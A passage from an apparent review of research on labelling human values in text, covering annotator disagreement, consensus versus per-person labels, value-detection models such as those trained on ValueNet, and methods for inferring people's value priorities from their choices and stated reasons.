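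Asking annotators the same question twice helps distinguish the careless group from the sincere one. In the careless group, a person repeats their answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, while everyone in the sincere group always does. Real people fall between the two, since even a sincere judgement can change from one day to the next. Comparing the same people across many posts also helps, because careless mistakes come from different people each time, while an unusual idea of security keeps affecting the same people's answers.

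Epstein and colleagues found direct evidence that annotators' priorities affect what they see. For eight of the nineteen values, annotators who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. The eight are achievement, stimulation, both kinds of power, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Chance would produce about one such result in nineteen tests at the usual 5% level. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. A general habit of choosing high numbers, both on the value questionnaire and when rating posts, might explain part of the link.

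If people do project their own values onto texts, then recognising a value and caring about it are less separate in practice than the definitions of grounding and priority profile suggest. A dataset labelled mostly by ambitious people would contain more achievement labels than if other people had labelled the same texts. A model trained on it would learn those annotators' priorities as if they were facts about the texts.

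Carelessness alone can't easily explain why disagreement is predictable. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used the Touché23-ValueEval arguments, for which individual workers' answers are available as well as the merged labels. One argument is that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas forward. One worker linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers took the eight most frequent values and the four workers with the most arguments in common, and trained models to predict from an argument's text whether those workers would disagree about a value.

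The best model for predicting which arguments annotators would disagree on reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of predicted disputes that were real with the share of real disputes that the model caught. The result suggests that the disputes weren't just random slips, since the text would give no clue to those. It doesn't show whether the disputed arguments were vague or touched on values that the annotators understood differently, because a model could detect either from the wording.

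Homayounirad and colleagues also tried to predict disagreement indirectly, by predicting each worker's labels and checking where the predictions differed. This scored only 0.25 to 0.36, worse than guessing. It seems to be much easier to predict whether people will disagree about an argument than to predict each person's labels.

### Consensus, distributions and per-person labels

These causes of disagreement affect how a dataset should store its labels. Datasets usually store a consensus label. To produce one, senior experts in the nine-language project reviewed the disputed passages and either chose a label or discarded the annotation. This works well when the dissenter has made a mistake, but Scharfbillig and colleagues admit that it may also favour the curators' own interpretations. They describe the labels as approximations guided by theory.

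A label distribution records the share of people who gave each answer. The best-known example in this area is Scruples, a dataset of real-life anecdotes with an online community's votes on who was in the wrong. Because it includes how the votes split, a model can learn how much people disagree about each anecdote.

Distributions need many annotators, because with only three, the share who see a value can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. Distributions also don't record who gave which answer. Suppose ten people judge two acts, and on each act five say "security" and five say "conformity". The distributions are the same whether or not the same five people say "security" both times. If the same five do, the group probably interprets the values in two different ways. If different people do, the answers may be closer to random.

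Keeping each person's label preserves that information. DICES and PRISM, two datasets of people's judgements of AI systems, include ratings from people of varied backgrounds and facts about each rater, so researchers can check whether opinions differ by age or ethnicity, for instance. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURIHARMS* that neither dataset was designed to concentrate on cases where people are likely to disagree, and they built a benchmark that does.

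PluriHarms contains 150 requests that someone might make to a chatbot. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of existing test requests at eleven levels of harm, from innocent to plainly dangerous, and mostly chose versions from the middle of that range. They asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful each request was, from 0 to 100. Everyone rated all 150, so differences between people can't come from seeing different requests. The participants also answered questions about their background, empathy and moral views, and completed a ten-item survey of Schwartz's values.

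Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings, while the participants' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Ratings tended to be higher from people who had seen more abuse online, for example, and lower from people with more education. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between requests, which limits how much any trait could explain. They also merged the Schwartz survey with the other psychological measures into three broad factors, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of people's values.

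A person's earlier ratings were much more informative. When Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 requests, its predictions for the other 50 were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when they showed it the whole group's average ratings. When GPT-4.1 summarised each person's ratings as a description of their values and predicted from that description alone, the error was 23.3 points, so the description evidently left out much of what the ratings contained.

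Some of this gain may come from differences in how people use a scale. If one participant rates everything twenty points higher than average, a model can pick that up from her examples without learning anything about her values. Even so, the comparison suggests that a dataset should keep many answers from each person on shared items, and that a list of demographic traits is a poor substitute.

### What majority voting lost in HateXplain

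HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hateful, offensive or normal. The choice between "hateful" and "offensive" depends on where a person draws the line, much as value labels do, though these aren't Schwartz values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined what happens when a majority vote decides between the two labels.

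The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On each of those posts, a majority vote discards at least one judgement in three, which amounts to about 16% of all judgements. In the test set, workers split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues see this as evidence that the boundary between the two labels is contested. But the labels can be paired in only three ways, so about a third of the disputes would fall between these two even if disputes were spread evenly.

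They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model that researchers often use for classification. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from label distributions, so that a two-to-one vote became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 workers, and its prediction was the average of these outputs.

| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes |
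|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Label distribution | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Per-person labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

All three did much worse on disputed posts, and keeping the minority's labels didn't help. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no fix at the training stage will work and that the annotation has to change. They recommend a graded scale of harm instead of separate categories, and annotators from the communities that the posts target. They add that these annotators would need fair pay and support, since the work exposes them to abuse aimed at people like themselves.

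Their results don't fully support this conclusion, because accuracy here means matching the majority label. A model that had learned the minority's view perfectly would score worse for expressing it. The per-person version also averages its outputs at the end, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back the pooling that separate outputs were supposed to avoid. A fairer test would check whether each output predicts its own worker's labels on new posts.

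The confidence figures are more convincing. When the model trained on majority labels made a mistake on a post that divided the workers between "hateful" and "offensive", it was 71% confident on average. The model trained on each person's labels was about 50% confident. Majority voting had removed the evidence that workers disagreed about these posts, and a moderator relying on the first model would have less reason to check its decision.

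HateXplain also allows an unusual test for carelessness, because its workers highlighted the words that justified their labels. A worker who had misread a post would probably highlight different words from the others. For pairs of workers who had split between "hateful" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. This overlap was at least 0.5 in 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. On average, workers who chose different labels overlapped about as much as workers who chose the same one. So most workers who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things and judged them differently. It's still possible that some read carefully but forgot how the instructions defined "hateful".

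### How much of the disagreement is error

More researchers who build language datasets now think disagreement is worth keeping. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue for a strong version of this view in *Position*. They distinguish annotation error, where someone gives a label for an invalid reason such as misunderstanding the instructions, from human label variation, where people have legitimate grounds for different answers. They say researchers first treated variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve a model's performance. They want preserving this variation to be a goal in itself, because a dataset meant to teach a system human values should contain the values people really have.

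Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. The annotators disagreed on over 30% of the items, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. People disagree even on tasks that seem to be matters of logic. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction.

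But a quarter is a lot of error to preserve, and Xu and colleagues concede that separating error from variation remains an open problem. They add that asking annotators to explain their labels helps but doesn't solve it. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that in their own data, which has three workers per post, a two-to-one split may just mean that one worker misread the post.

This is a particular problem for personal models. If a tired annotator marks a few posts about obedience as self-direction by mistake, the consensus label will usually still be right because other annotators labeled the same posts. But a model trained to predict her answers will learn her mistakes as if they were her views, and an agent acting for her could repeat them. Showing every annotator a few items twice would at least give a rough estimate of how often each one makes mistakes. Researchers could then put more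 trust in the labels of consistent annotators, even when their answers are unusual.

Sometimes a system also has to act on one answer even when annotators disagree. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues a single binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A value dataset can likewise release a consensus label together with the individual answers. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed, originally included only average scores, but its creators later added the individual annotations.

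## Models trained on value labels

ValueNet stores one label per scenario and leaves out any dissent, so a model trained on it learns what most workers said about an act. Qiu and colleagues trained several such models, each a learned grounding function that scores a described situation on a named value from −1 to +1.

### From a sentence to ten scores

The models are built on text encoders such as BERT, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning. Qiu and colleagues put a marker for one value in front of the scenario, for example the marker for power followed by "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed". A final layer turns the encoder's numbers into a single score for that value. Repeating this with each of the ten markers gives the scenario one score per value.

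Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its score and the workers' label. If the label is +1 and the model returns 0.3, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on 2,138 scenarios that the models hadn't seen, rounding each score to the nearest whole number. They trained one encoder, BART, to choose directly between the three labels instead. They also tested fastText, an older and much simpler method that largely ignores word order.

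| Model | Accuracy | F1 on "no" | F1 on "unrelated" | F1 on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| DistilBERT | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| BERT | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| BART | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

BERT's 0.61 isn't much better than fastText's 0.58, and it is well below human performance. At least three of the four workers gave the answer that became the label, so a worker's answer matches the label at least 75% of the time. That figure overstates human performance, because the workers' own answers decided the label. BERT was particularly bad at identifying when an act serves a value, and found only 39% of the "yes" scenarios.

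BART has the highest accuracy, but its F1 of 0.00 on "no" means that it didn't correctly identify any acts that thwart a value. These two figures can't both be right. FastText found 76% of the "no" scenarios, 44% of the "unrelated" ones and 35% of the "yes" ones, so its overall accuracy can only be 58% if more than 40% of the test scenarios are labelled "no". The paper reports that BART found 83% of the "unrelated" scenarios and 49% of the "yes" ones. If it got all the "no" scenarios wrong, its accuracy would be below 50%, which is lower than FastText's.

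A numbering mistake is a likely explanation for the zero. Software often numbers three classes 0, 1 and 2, while ValueNet's labels are −1, 0 and +1. If someone mixed up the two systems, BART's 0.76 is its score on "no" and its 0.54 is for "unrelated", which would be close to the other models' results. Qiu and colleagues attribute BART's high accuracy to its training as a classifier and don't comment on the zero.

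Accuracy also depends heavily on the value. On the original dataset, BERT scored 0.60 for tradition but only 0.35 for power, about what random guessing among three labels would achieve. Changing the training data had mixed results. Removing some of the many benevolence scenarios to balance the dataset made the model worse at benevolence. Relabelling disputed scenarios as "unrelated" raised BERT's F1 on that label from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered it on "yes" from 0.51 to 0.41.

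Each scenario has a label for only one value, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the model's other nine scores. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be better at telling values apart.

Newer language models do better on the same data. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the version of ValueNet with relabelled scenarios. BERT and RoBERTa scored between 0.55 and 0.61, much as before, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.70 to 0.78 with only written instructions. The researchers' own system reached 0.78 to 0.80. It runs a smaller model several times for a first guess and passes only the uncertain values to GPT-4o-mini. When asked about one value at a time, GPT models tended to answer yes, doing so in over 60% of cases, so an agent built on such a model would detect values at stake in almost every situation.

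### Rewarding a chatbot for staying in character

Qiu and colleagues then used the scores to train chatbots on PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" and "I have four children". The chatbots first learned to imitate the human speakers. After that, the researchers alternated imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward.

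The reward is meant to be high when the chatbot's utterances express the same values as its character description. The printed algorithm calculates it as follows:

1. Score every character sentence and every utterance on the ten values.
2. Compare each utterance with each character sentence by multiplying their scores value by value and adding up the products. After rescaling, the result lies between −1 and +1.
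3. Keep the best match for each utterance, and call it *r*.
4. Count how many utterances have the same character sentence as their best match, and add 1. Call this γ.
5. Give the utterance a reward of sign(*r*) × |*r*| to the power of sign(*r*) × γ, where sign(*r*) is +1 for a positive match and −1 for a negative one.

The algorithm then adds up the rewards and divides by the number of character sentences. The exponent γ is meant to stop the chatbot from repeating the same fact about itself.

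| Best match *r* | Utterances sharing that character sentence | Reward for each utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8³ = 0.51 |
| −0.9 | 1 | −(0.9⁻²) = −1.23 |
| −0.1 | 1 | −(0.1⁻²) = −100 |

The formula works for positive matches. Two utterances that match different character sentences earn 1.28 in total, while two that match the same one earn 1.02. For negative matches, the formula is backwards, because it penalizes slight mismatches more than severe ones. An utterance that clashes with the whole character loses 1.23 points, but one that is very slightly out of character loses 100. The penalty grows without limit as a negative match approaches zero, although a match of exactly zero carries no penalty.

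Slight clashes are also likely to be the most common negative matches, because the algorithm keeps the best of at least five comparisons. Using 1/γ as the exponent for negative matches would fix the problem, giving penalties of 0.95 for the strong clash and 0.32 for the slight one. The experiments' code may have used a different formula from the printed one, since training with the printed formula's penalties would probably be very unstable.

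The chatbots improved a little. In one test, the model had to pick the human speaker's actual reply from a list of candidates. The value reward raised the accuracy of the chatbot DialoGPT from 20.2% to 21.0%, and from 15.8% to 18.8% when the character descriptions were reworded. GPT-2, an older language model, improved by about two percentage points with both the original and the reworded descriptions. On the reworded descriptions, however, GPT-2's replies shared fewer words with the human ones than they did without the reward (an F1 of 17.9% against 18.3%), although Qiu and colleagues report gains on every measure.

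These tests measure how well the chatbot predicts what a person said, not whether it expresses its character's values. A character who likes skiing will probably talk about skiing, and a reward for staying on topic might have helped just as much. Qiu and colleagues don't compare their reward with one like that.

### Where the character's priorities come from

The chatbot's priorities come entirely from the character description. A model can learn from ValueNet's labels that skiing is exciting, but not that this character would rather ski than stay safe. If the researchers replaced "I like to ski" with "I never leave the house without checking the locks", the same value model would reward different utterances without retraining.

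In an example from *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), workers judge whether someone who values benevolence would do or say "today I buried and mourned a rat". The question assumes that the person holds the value, so the answer can't show how many people do, or how strongly.

That paper applies the value model to LIGHT, a text adventure game set in a fantasy world, where the computer has to predict what a character will say, do or feel next. One part of the system keeps track of who is carrying what and rules out impossible actions, such as handing over a crown that the character doesn't have. Another part scores the remaining options from the conversation so far. The value model then reorders the top three according to how well they fit the character. Its measure of fit is

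*u*(*a*) = √[Σ (*f*ᵥ(*p*) − *f*ᵥ(*a*))²]

where *f*ᵥ(*p*) is the score of the character description on value *v*, *f*ᵥ(*a*) is the score of the action, and the sum covers all ten values. Suppose that a servant's description scores 0.8 on conformity and −0.5 on stimulation, and ignore the other values. Obeying an order, with scores of 0.7 and −0.2, gives √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Sneaking out to explore the castle, with scores of −0.6 and 0.8, gives 1.91. The paper calls this number a utility and says the agent maximises it, but it's a distance, so the best action is the one with the smallest number. An agent that really maximised it would send the servant exploring.

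A distance makes the character's scores a target, so an action that scores 1.0 on conformity fits the servant worse than one that scores 0.8, whereas in the weighted sum used earlier, serving an important value more is always better. An action unrelated to conformity also counts as a poor fit under a distance, even if it's perfectly acceptable to a conformist.

Adding the value model raised the accuracy of predicted actions from 54.5% to 56.4% in familiar settings and from 55.4% to 57.5% in new ones. People scored 62.0% and 71.9% on a subset of the data. Predictions of what characters would say improved by only 0.3 percentage points. The value model's benefit is limited because it can't correct a prediction when the right answer isn't already in the top three.

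### Ranking actions by a user's stated weights

A system can ask a real user, who has no character description, what matters to her. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks possible actions using a user's own ratings of six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. These values were chosen for life at home and only partly overlap with Schwartz's.

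GPT-4 generated the training data. The researchers gave it a set of values and asked for a household scenario that involved them without naming them. GPT-4 then listed ten possible actions and scored each one from −1 to +1 on every value. In a separate session, it identified the values involved from the text alone, and the researchers discarded examples where the two sets differed. Four people reviewed the rest, leaving 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

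Luo and colleagues trained a small network on this data to score scenarios and actions. On new scenarios, 66.7% of its scores were within 0.2 of GPT-4's, compared with 51.6% for Gemini-1.5-flash, the best of the models they tested without training on this data. The comparison favours the network because it was trained on thousands of GPT-4's scores and could learn GPT-4's scoring patterns. The test doesn't measure whether people would agree with the scores.

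To rank the actions, the system combines these scores with the user's ratings, which run from 0 to 1:

1. It exaggerates the ratings, so that 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12, on the theory that people avoid the ends of a scale.
2. It adjusts each action's score on each value. The adjusted score is 70% the original score and 30% a bonus for how closely the size of the score, ignoring its sign, matches the user's exaggerated rating.
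3. It scales the adjusted scores by how relevant the value is to the scenario.
4. It compares every pair of actions on each value, using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model, and weights the results by the user's ratings. An action's final score is its average result for it minus its average result against it, a method called PROMETHEE.

The bonus in the second step makes the system underestimate how much a safety-conscious user would mind danger. For example, if a user rates safety at 0.8, the system turns this into 0.95. An action that scores 0 on safety then gets an adjusted score of 0.01, one that scores +0.9 gets 0.91, and one that scores −0.9 gets −0.35. The safe action gains 0.90 over the neutral one, but the dangerous action loses only 0.36, because it also gets the bonus for having an effect on safety that matches the strength of the user's concern.

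To compare the system with people, Luo and colleagues had 40 participants rate the six values and then rank four to six actions in each of 11 scenarios. In one, you have just poured the last of the orange juice and notice your housemate looking at you. You could share it, give it away, play rock-paper-scissors for it, or drink it and apologise later. The system and several language models then predicted the participants' rankings from their ratings.

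| Method | Correct first choice | Similarity of the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 21% | 60% |
| ValuePilot without the user's weights | 31.8% | 61.1% |
| ValuePilot without the bonus | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 69.2% |
| Full ValuePilot | 46.1% | 73.2% |

The similarity measure takes the share of actions that two rankings have in common in the first place, the first two places, and so on, and averages these shares. A random ranking scores about 60%, so 73.2% is only about 13 points above random. The user's weights still matter a lot. Without them, the system's rankings were barely better than random, although it still picked the right first choice almost a third of the time.

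ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5 is less certain. Without the bonus, ValuePilot was slightly worse than GPT-5 on similarity, though still better on first choices. Luo and colleagues set the bonus at 30% because that value gave the best match with human choices, and they don't mention using a separate group of people to set it. If they used the same 40 participants, the final figures are too optimistic.

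The study may also overstate how well stated weights predict behaviour. Participants rated the values, marked which ones each action involved, and then ranked the actions with instructions to follow their stated preferences. Someone who has just rated fairness as important will probably rank sharing the juice highly, even if she might not share it in practice. Luo and colleagues note that direct ratings may miss how much people care about one value relative to another.

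### Which values newer models confuse

Any system of this kind depends on recognising the right values, and two 2026 studies test how well models do that. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used about 74,000 sentences from the news articles and manifestos that experts had labelled in the nine-language project, translated into English where necessary. The models had to find any of Schwartz's nineteen values in a sentence without seeing the surrounding text.

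A model based on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached an F1 of 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expressed any value. About half the sentences did, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.67. Identifying the particular values was much harder, and the best combination of models reached a macro-F1 of 0.332. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all nineteen values, so rare values such as humility count as much as common ones.

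Much of the improvement came from choosing a better cut-off for assigning labels. A model estimates the probability that each value is present, and researchers usually assign the label if this is above 50%, but the estimates for rare values hardly ever reach that level. The better cut-off raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 with no change to the model. Adding word lists, topics or neighbouring sentences made no reliable difference. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than the best combination, but Yeste and Rosso limited themselves to one consumer graphics card, so their results don't show what the largest models can do.

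The low scores partly reflect the labels, on which the experts themselves often disagreed even though they could read the whole document.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave models an easier task. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's original ten values, and asked 21 language models to rank the three values each text expressed most clearly. One model often failed to give a usable answer, so they left it out of the main analysis. The other 20 put the right value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time. The best, Gemma-4-26B, put it first 85.9% of the time.

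Two other language models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, originally chose the value counted as correct for each text. The researchers kept only texts on which both models agreed, then took the highest-scoring ones, so the test contains texts that were unusually easy for language models to classify. Two people then labeled each text independently. Individual labels matched the models' choice 78.1% of the time, but the two people agreed with each other only 62.4% of the time. Gemma may therefore have scored 85.9% because it labels texts more like the models that made the answer key, not because it understands values better than people do.

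Bad labels don't explain most of the errors, though. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label, the models' average accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.6%.

The errors follow Schwartz's circle. Just over half were mix-ups between neighbouring values, about twice as many as chance would produce given how often each model uses each label. When a model chose a neighbour of the right value, the right value was usually its second or third choice (87.5% of the time). Many of the mix-ups also went mostly in one direction:

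| Right value | Model's first choice | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

A model could, for instance, read a demand for equal rights as a story about kindness to individuals. For an agent that weighs values, this is worse than a random mistake. Suppose a user gives universalism a weight of 0.5 and benevolence 0.1. If the agent reads help for distant strangers as benevolence, it will repeatedly count that help for a fifth of what it's worth to her. The size of the problem depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma made comparatively few such mistakes.

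Some of this may be easy to fix, because the researchers gave the models only the names of the ten values, whereas the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "benevolence" could reasonably apply it to kindness towards strangers, which Schwartz's narrower definition excludes.

### From recognising values to ranking them

An interview offers more evidence of what matters most to a person than a single sentence does, but even experts find interviews hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts read interviews with 12 people from China and picked each person's most prominent values. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.389), and a majority vote then determined three values per interview.

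The study scores language models separately on which three values they name and how they order them, so a model can get credit for naming security, tradition and benevolence when it puts them in the wrong order. The right order would still describe only the interview, which may not reflect the person's priorities. People may talk at length about security because the interviewer asked about crime, and hardly mention a value they take for granted.

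In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from their answers to a standard Schwartz questionnaire, and a language model had inferred the other from their casual conversations with a chatbot. Three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. The language model did worst on values that had never come up in conversation, but it did well on some questions that people had found hard to answer in the abstract. One participant said his answer to many of those questions was that it depends.

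## Value priorities inferred from people's choices

Many people find it hard to say how much a value matters to them in general, but their choices between concrete options are also evidence of their priorities. Someone who pays extra for cleaner electricity gives up money for the environment, which limits how she could be weighting the two.

### How a choice narrows down the weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route is quicker but uses more fuel because of congestion. Both scores are negative because they measure time and fuel used.

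| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

Let *w* be the driver's weight on efficiency and 1 − *w* her weight on sustainability. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so it has the higher score when 0.8 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 0.3 × *w*, which means *w* is below 0.727. If she takes the highway, we can rule out every weight above 0.727.

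We can't conclude that she puts sustainability first. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability (*w* = 0.667) would also take the highway, because it saves a lot of fuel for little extra time.

A second choice can narrow the range. Suppose that on another trip the faster route is 0.6 better on efficiency and 0.8 worse on sustainability, and she takes it. Then 0.6 × *w* must be greater than 0.8 × (1 − *w*), so *w* is above 0.571. Together, the two trips put her weight between 0.571 and 0.727, so we now know that efficiency comes first. Close calls are the most informative choices. A third trip on which the faster route burns hardly any extra fuel would add nothing, since anyone whose weight is in that range would take it.

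When researchers fit the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice makes some weights less likely instead of ruling them out.

The weights also depend on the units, so calling one value "twice as important" as another means little without giving the scale. If we doubled all the efficiency scores by measuring time in smaller units, the driver with weights of two to one would need equal weights to make the same choices.

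Some choices don't narrow the range at all. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, discuss a person who has just installed solar panels. Suppose that panels score +1 on sustainability and +1 on saving money, and that doing nothing scores 0 on both. The panels then score *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 whatever *w* is. The purchase is equally consistent with putting sustainability first and putting money first, and observing more purchases like it wouldn't help. To tell the two priorities apart, we would need to see a choice where the values conflict, such as whether to take a green electricity contract that costs more. Liscio and colleagues add that the buyer may have had neither value in mind.

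### Asking people for their reasons

Another way to tell the two buyers apart is to ask them why they bought the panels. Liscio and colleagues tested this approach on a survey that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used in 2020 to plan its energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies and could then explain their choices in writing. 876 of them did so at least once, giving 3,229 motivations.

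Four annotators read the motivations and listed 18 values. Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent, and linked a value to a policy if at least 20 motivations for that policy mentioned it.

| Policy | Average points | Linked values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
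| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature |
| Focus on energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, self-determination |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation |

The simplest way to estimate priorities from the choices is to give each value all the points of the policies linked to it. But cost-effectiveness is linked to every policy, so it gets 100 points and ranks first, or joint first, for everyone.

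The table causes other problems that Liscio and colleagues don't mention. The two most popular policies are linked to all five values, so the points they receive, about half of the total, can't help rank the values. Self-determination can never rank above nature, because every policy linked to self-determination is also linked to nature. If a participant gave all 100 points to "residents do it themselves", all five values would tie, even though more than half of the value labels on motivations for that policy were self-determination.

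Liscio and colleagues compared this method with four others that use the motivations. To see how they differ, suppose a participant gives 60 points to the municipality and writes that somebody has to take charge, which counts as leadership. She gives the other 40 points to large-scale generation without a reason.

| Method | How it works | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Adds up the points of the policies linked to each value | Cost-effectiveness = nature > leadership = cooperation = self-determination |
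| Motivations only | Counts how often she mentions each value | Leadership > the other four |
| Tie-breaking | Starts from the choices, and puts a value she mentions above one she doesn't if they are tied | Cost-effectiveness = nature > leadership > cooperation = self-determination |
| Motivations before choices | If a value she doesn't mention ranks above one she gives as a reason for a policy, removes the link between the unmentioned value and that policy | Leadership = cooperation = self-determination > cost-effectiveness = nature |
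| Comparing motivations | Looks for conflicts between her reasons for different policies | Same as choices only |

The last method needs at least two motivations. If she had also supported "residents do it themselves" because of self-determination, the method would have removed the link between self-determination and the municipality's policy, and the link between leadership and the residents' policy.

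Liscio and colleagues also ran the last three methods in sequence, comparing motivations first and breaking ties last. For this participant, the combined method ranks leadership first, which seems right. But it also ranks cooperation and self-determination above cost-effectiveness and nature, although she mentioned none of the four. This happens because the method removes links only for values initially ranked above leadership, so cost-effectiveness and nature lose the municipality's 60 points while cooperation and self-determination keep them.

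### How well the estimates matched human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They could also answer that the values mattered equally or that they didn't know. They made 1,047 comparisons, and Liscio and colleagues kept 766 after removing the "don't know" answers.

Both evaluators judged the same pair of values for the same participant in 269 cases, and they agreed in only 122 of these (45%, kappa 0.247). On those 122, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as using choices alone. Putting motivations before choices also did well, but comparing motivations alone did slightly worse than using choices alone.

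Liscio and colleagues conclude that resolving conflicts between choices and motivations improves the estimates. The improvement over choices alone is large, but the test probably exaggerates it. The researchers compared the methods only on cases where they gave different results, which leaves out easy cases that every method gets right. The method based on choices was also particularly weak, because it put cost-effectiveness first for everyone. Using motivations alone worked about as well as the combined method, so it isn't clear that the choices added much to the motivations.

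The evaluators weren't the participants, either. They had read the participants' written motivations, so they may have relied on them, as the better methods do. Their agreement with those methods shows that people interpret the motivations similarly, but not that the motivations were the real reasons for the participants' choices.

Liscio and colleagues rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a participant's values influenced a choice, those values should appear in the participant's explanation of it. But people can choose by intuition and find reasons afterwards, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued about moral judgement. They may also leave out their actual reasons. For example, someone who bought solar panels to save money may prefer to give concern for the climate as the reason.

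The policies may also have influenced the reasons people gave. On average, leadership ranked first when Liscio and colleagues used motivations alone, but tied with self-determination for last when they used choices alone. About three quarters of the leadership labels came from motivations for the policy in which the municipality "takes the lead". In those motivations, some participants may have been describing the policy rather than their own priorities.

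### Deciding whom to ask again

A municipality can't interview every resident, so Liscio and colleagues looked for a way to choose whom to ask follow-up questions. They trained a language model to label the values in the motivations people gave for their choices, and used the labels to estimate each person's priorities. They then picked the people whose choices and motivations implied the most different value rankings, expecting those cases to reveal the model's worst mistakes.

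They simulated the follow-up with labels they already had. The model started with the labels for 10% of the participants available for training, and in each round it received the correct labels for another 39 people. For comparison, they tried picking people at random and picking the motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

None of the three strategies was clearly better. With each, the model did nearly as well after seeing about 30% of the motivations as after seeing all of them. Liscio and colleagues suggest that a gap between the two rankings may not be very informative in this survey, since large gaps were common. The average gap was 8 on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 20 (reversed rankings).

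Their strategy also tended to pick people who had written very little. Someone who mentions one value once has a ranking full of ties, which differs a lot from almost any ranking based on choices. That person's answer corrects only one or two labels, so the model learns less from it than from the answer of someone who wrote about all six policies. Nobody was asked anything in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would change their choices or their reasons when someone pointed out a conflict.

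### Learning weights from a sequence of actions

People often reveal their priorities over a series of actions instead of in a single choice. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from such behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use it to estimate how much weight an agent gives to each value:

1. They learn how far each action serves each value, using pairs of action sequences and a measure of how much better one sequence serves the value than the other.
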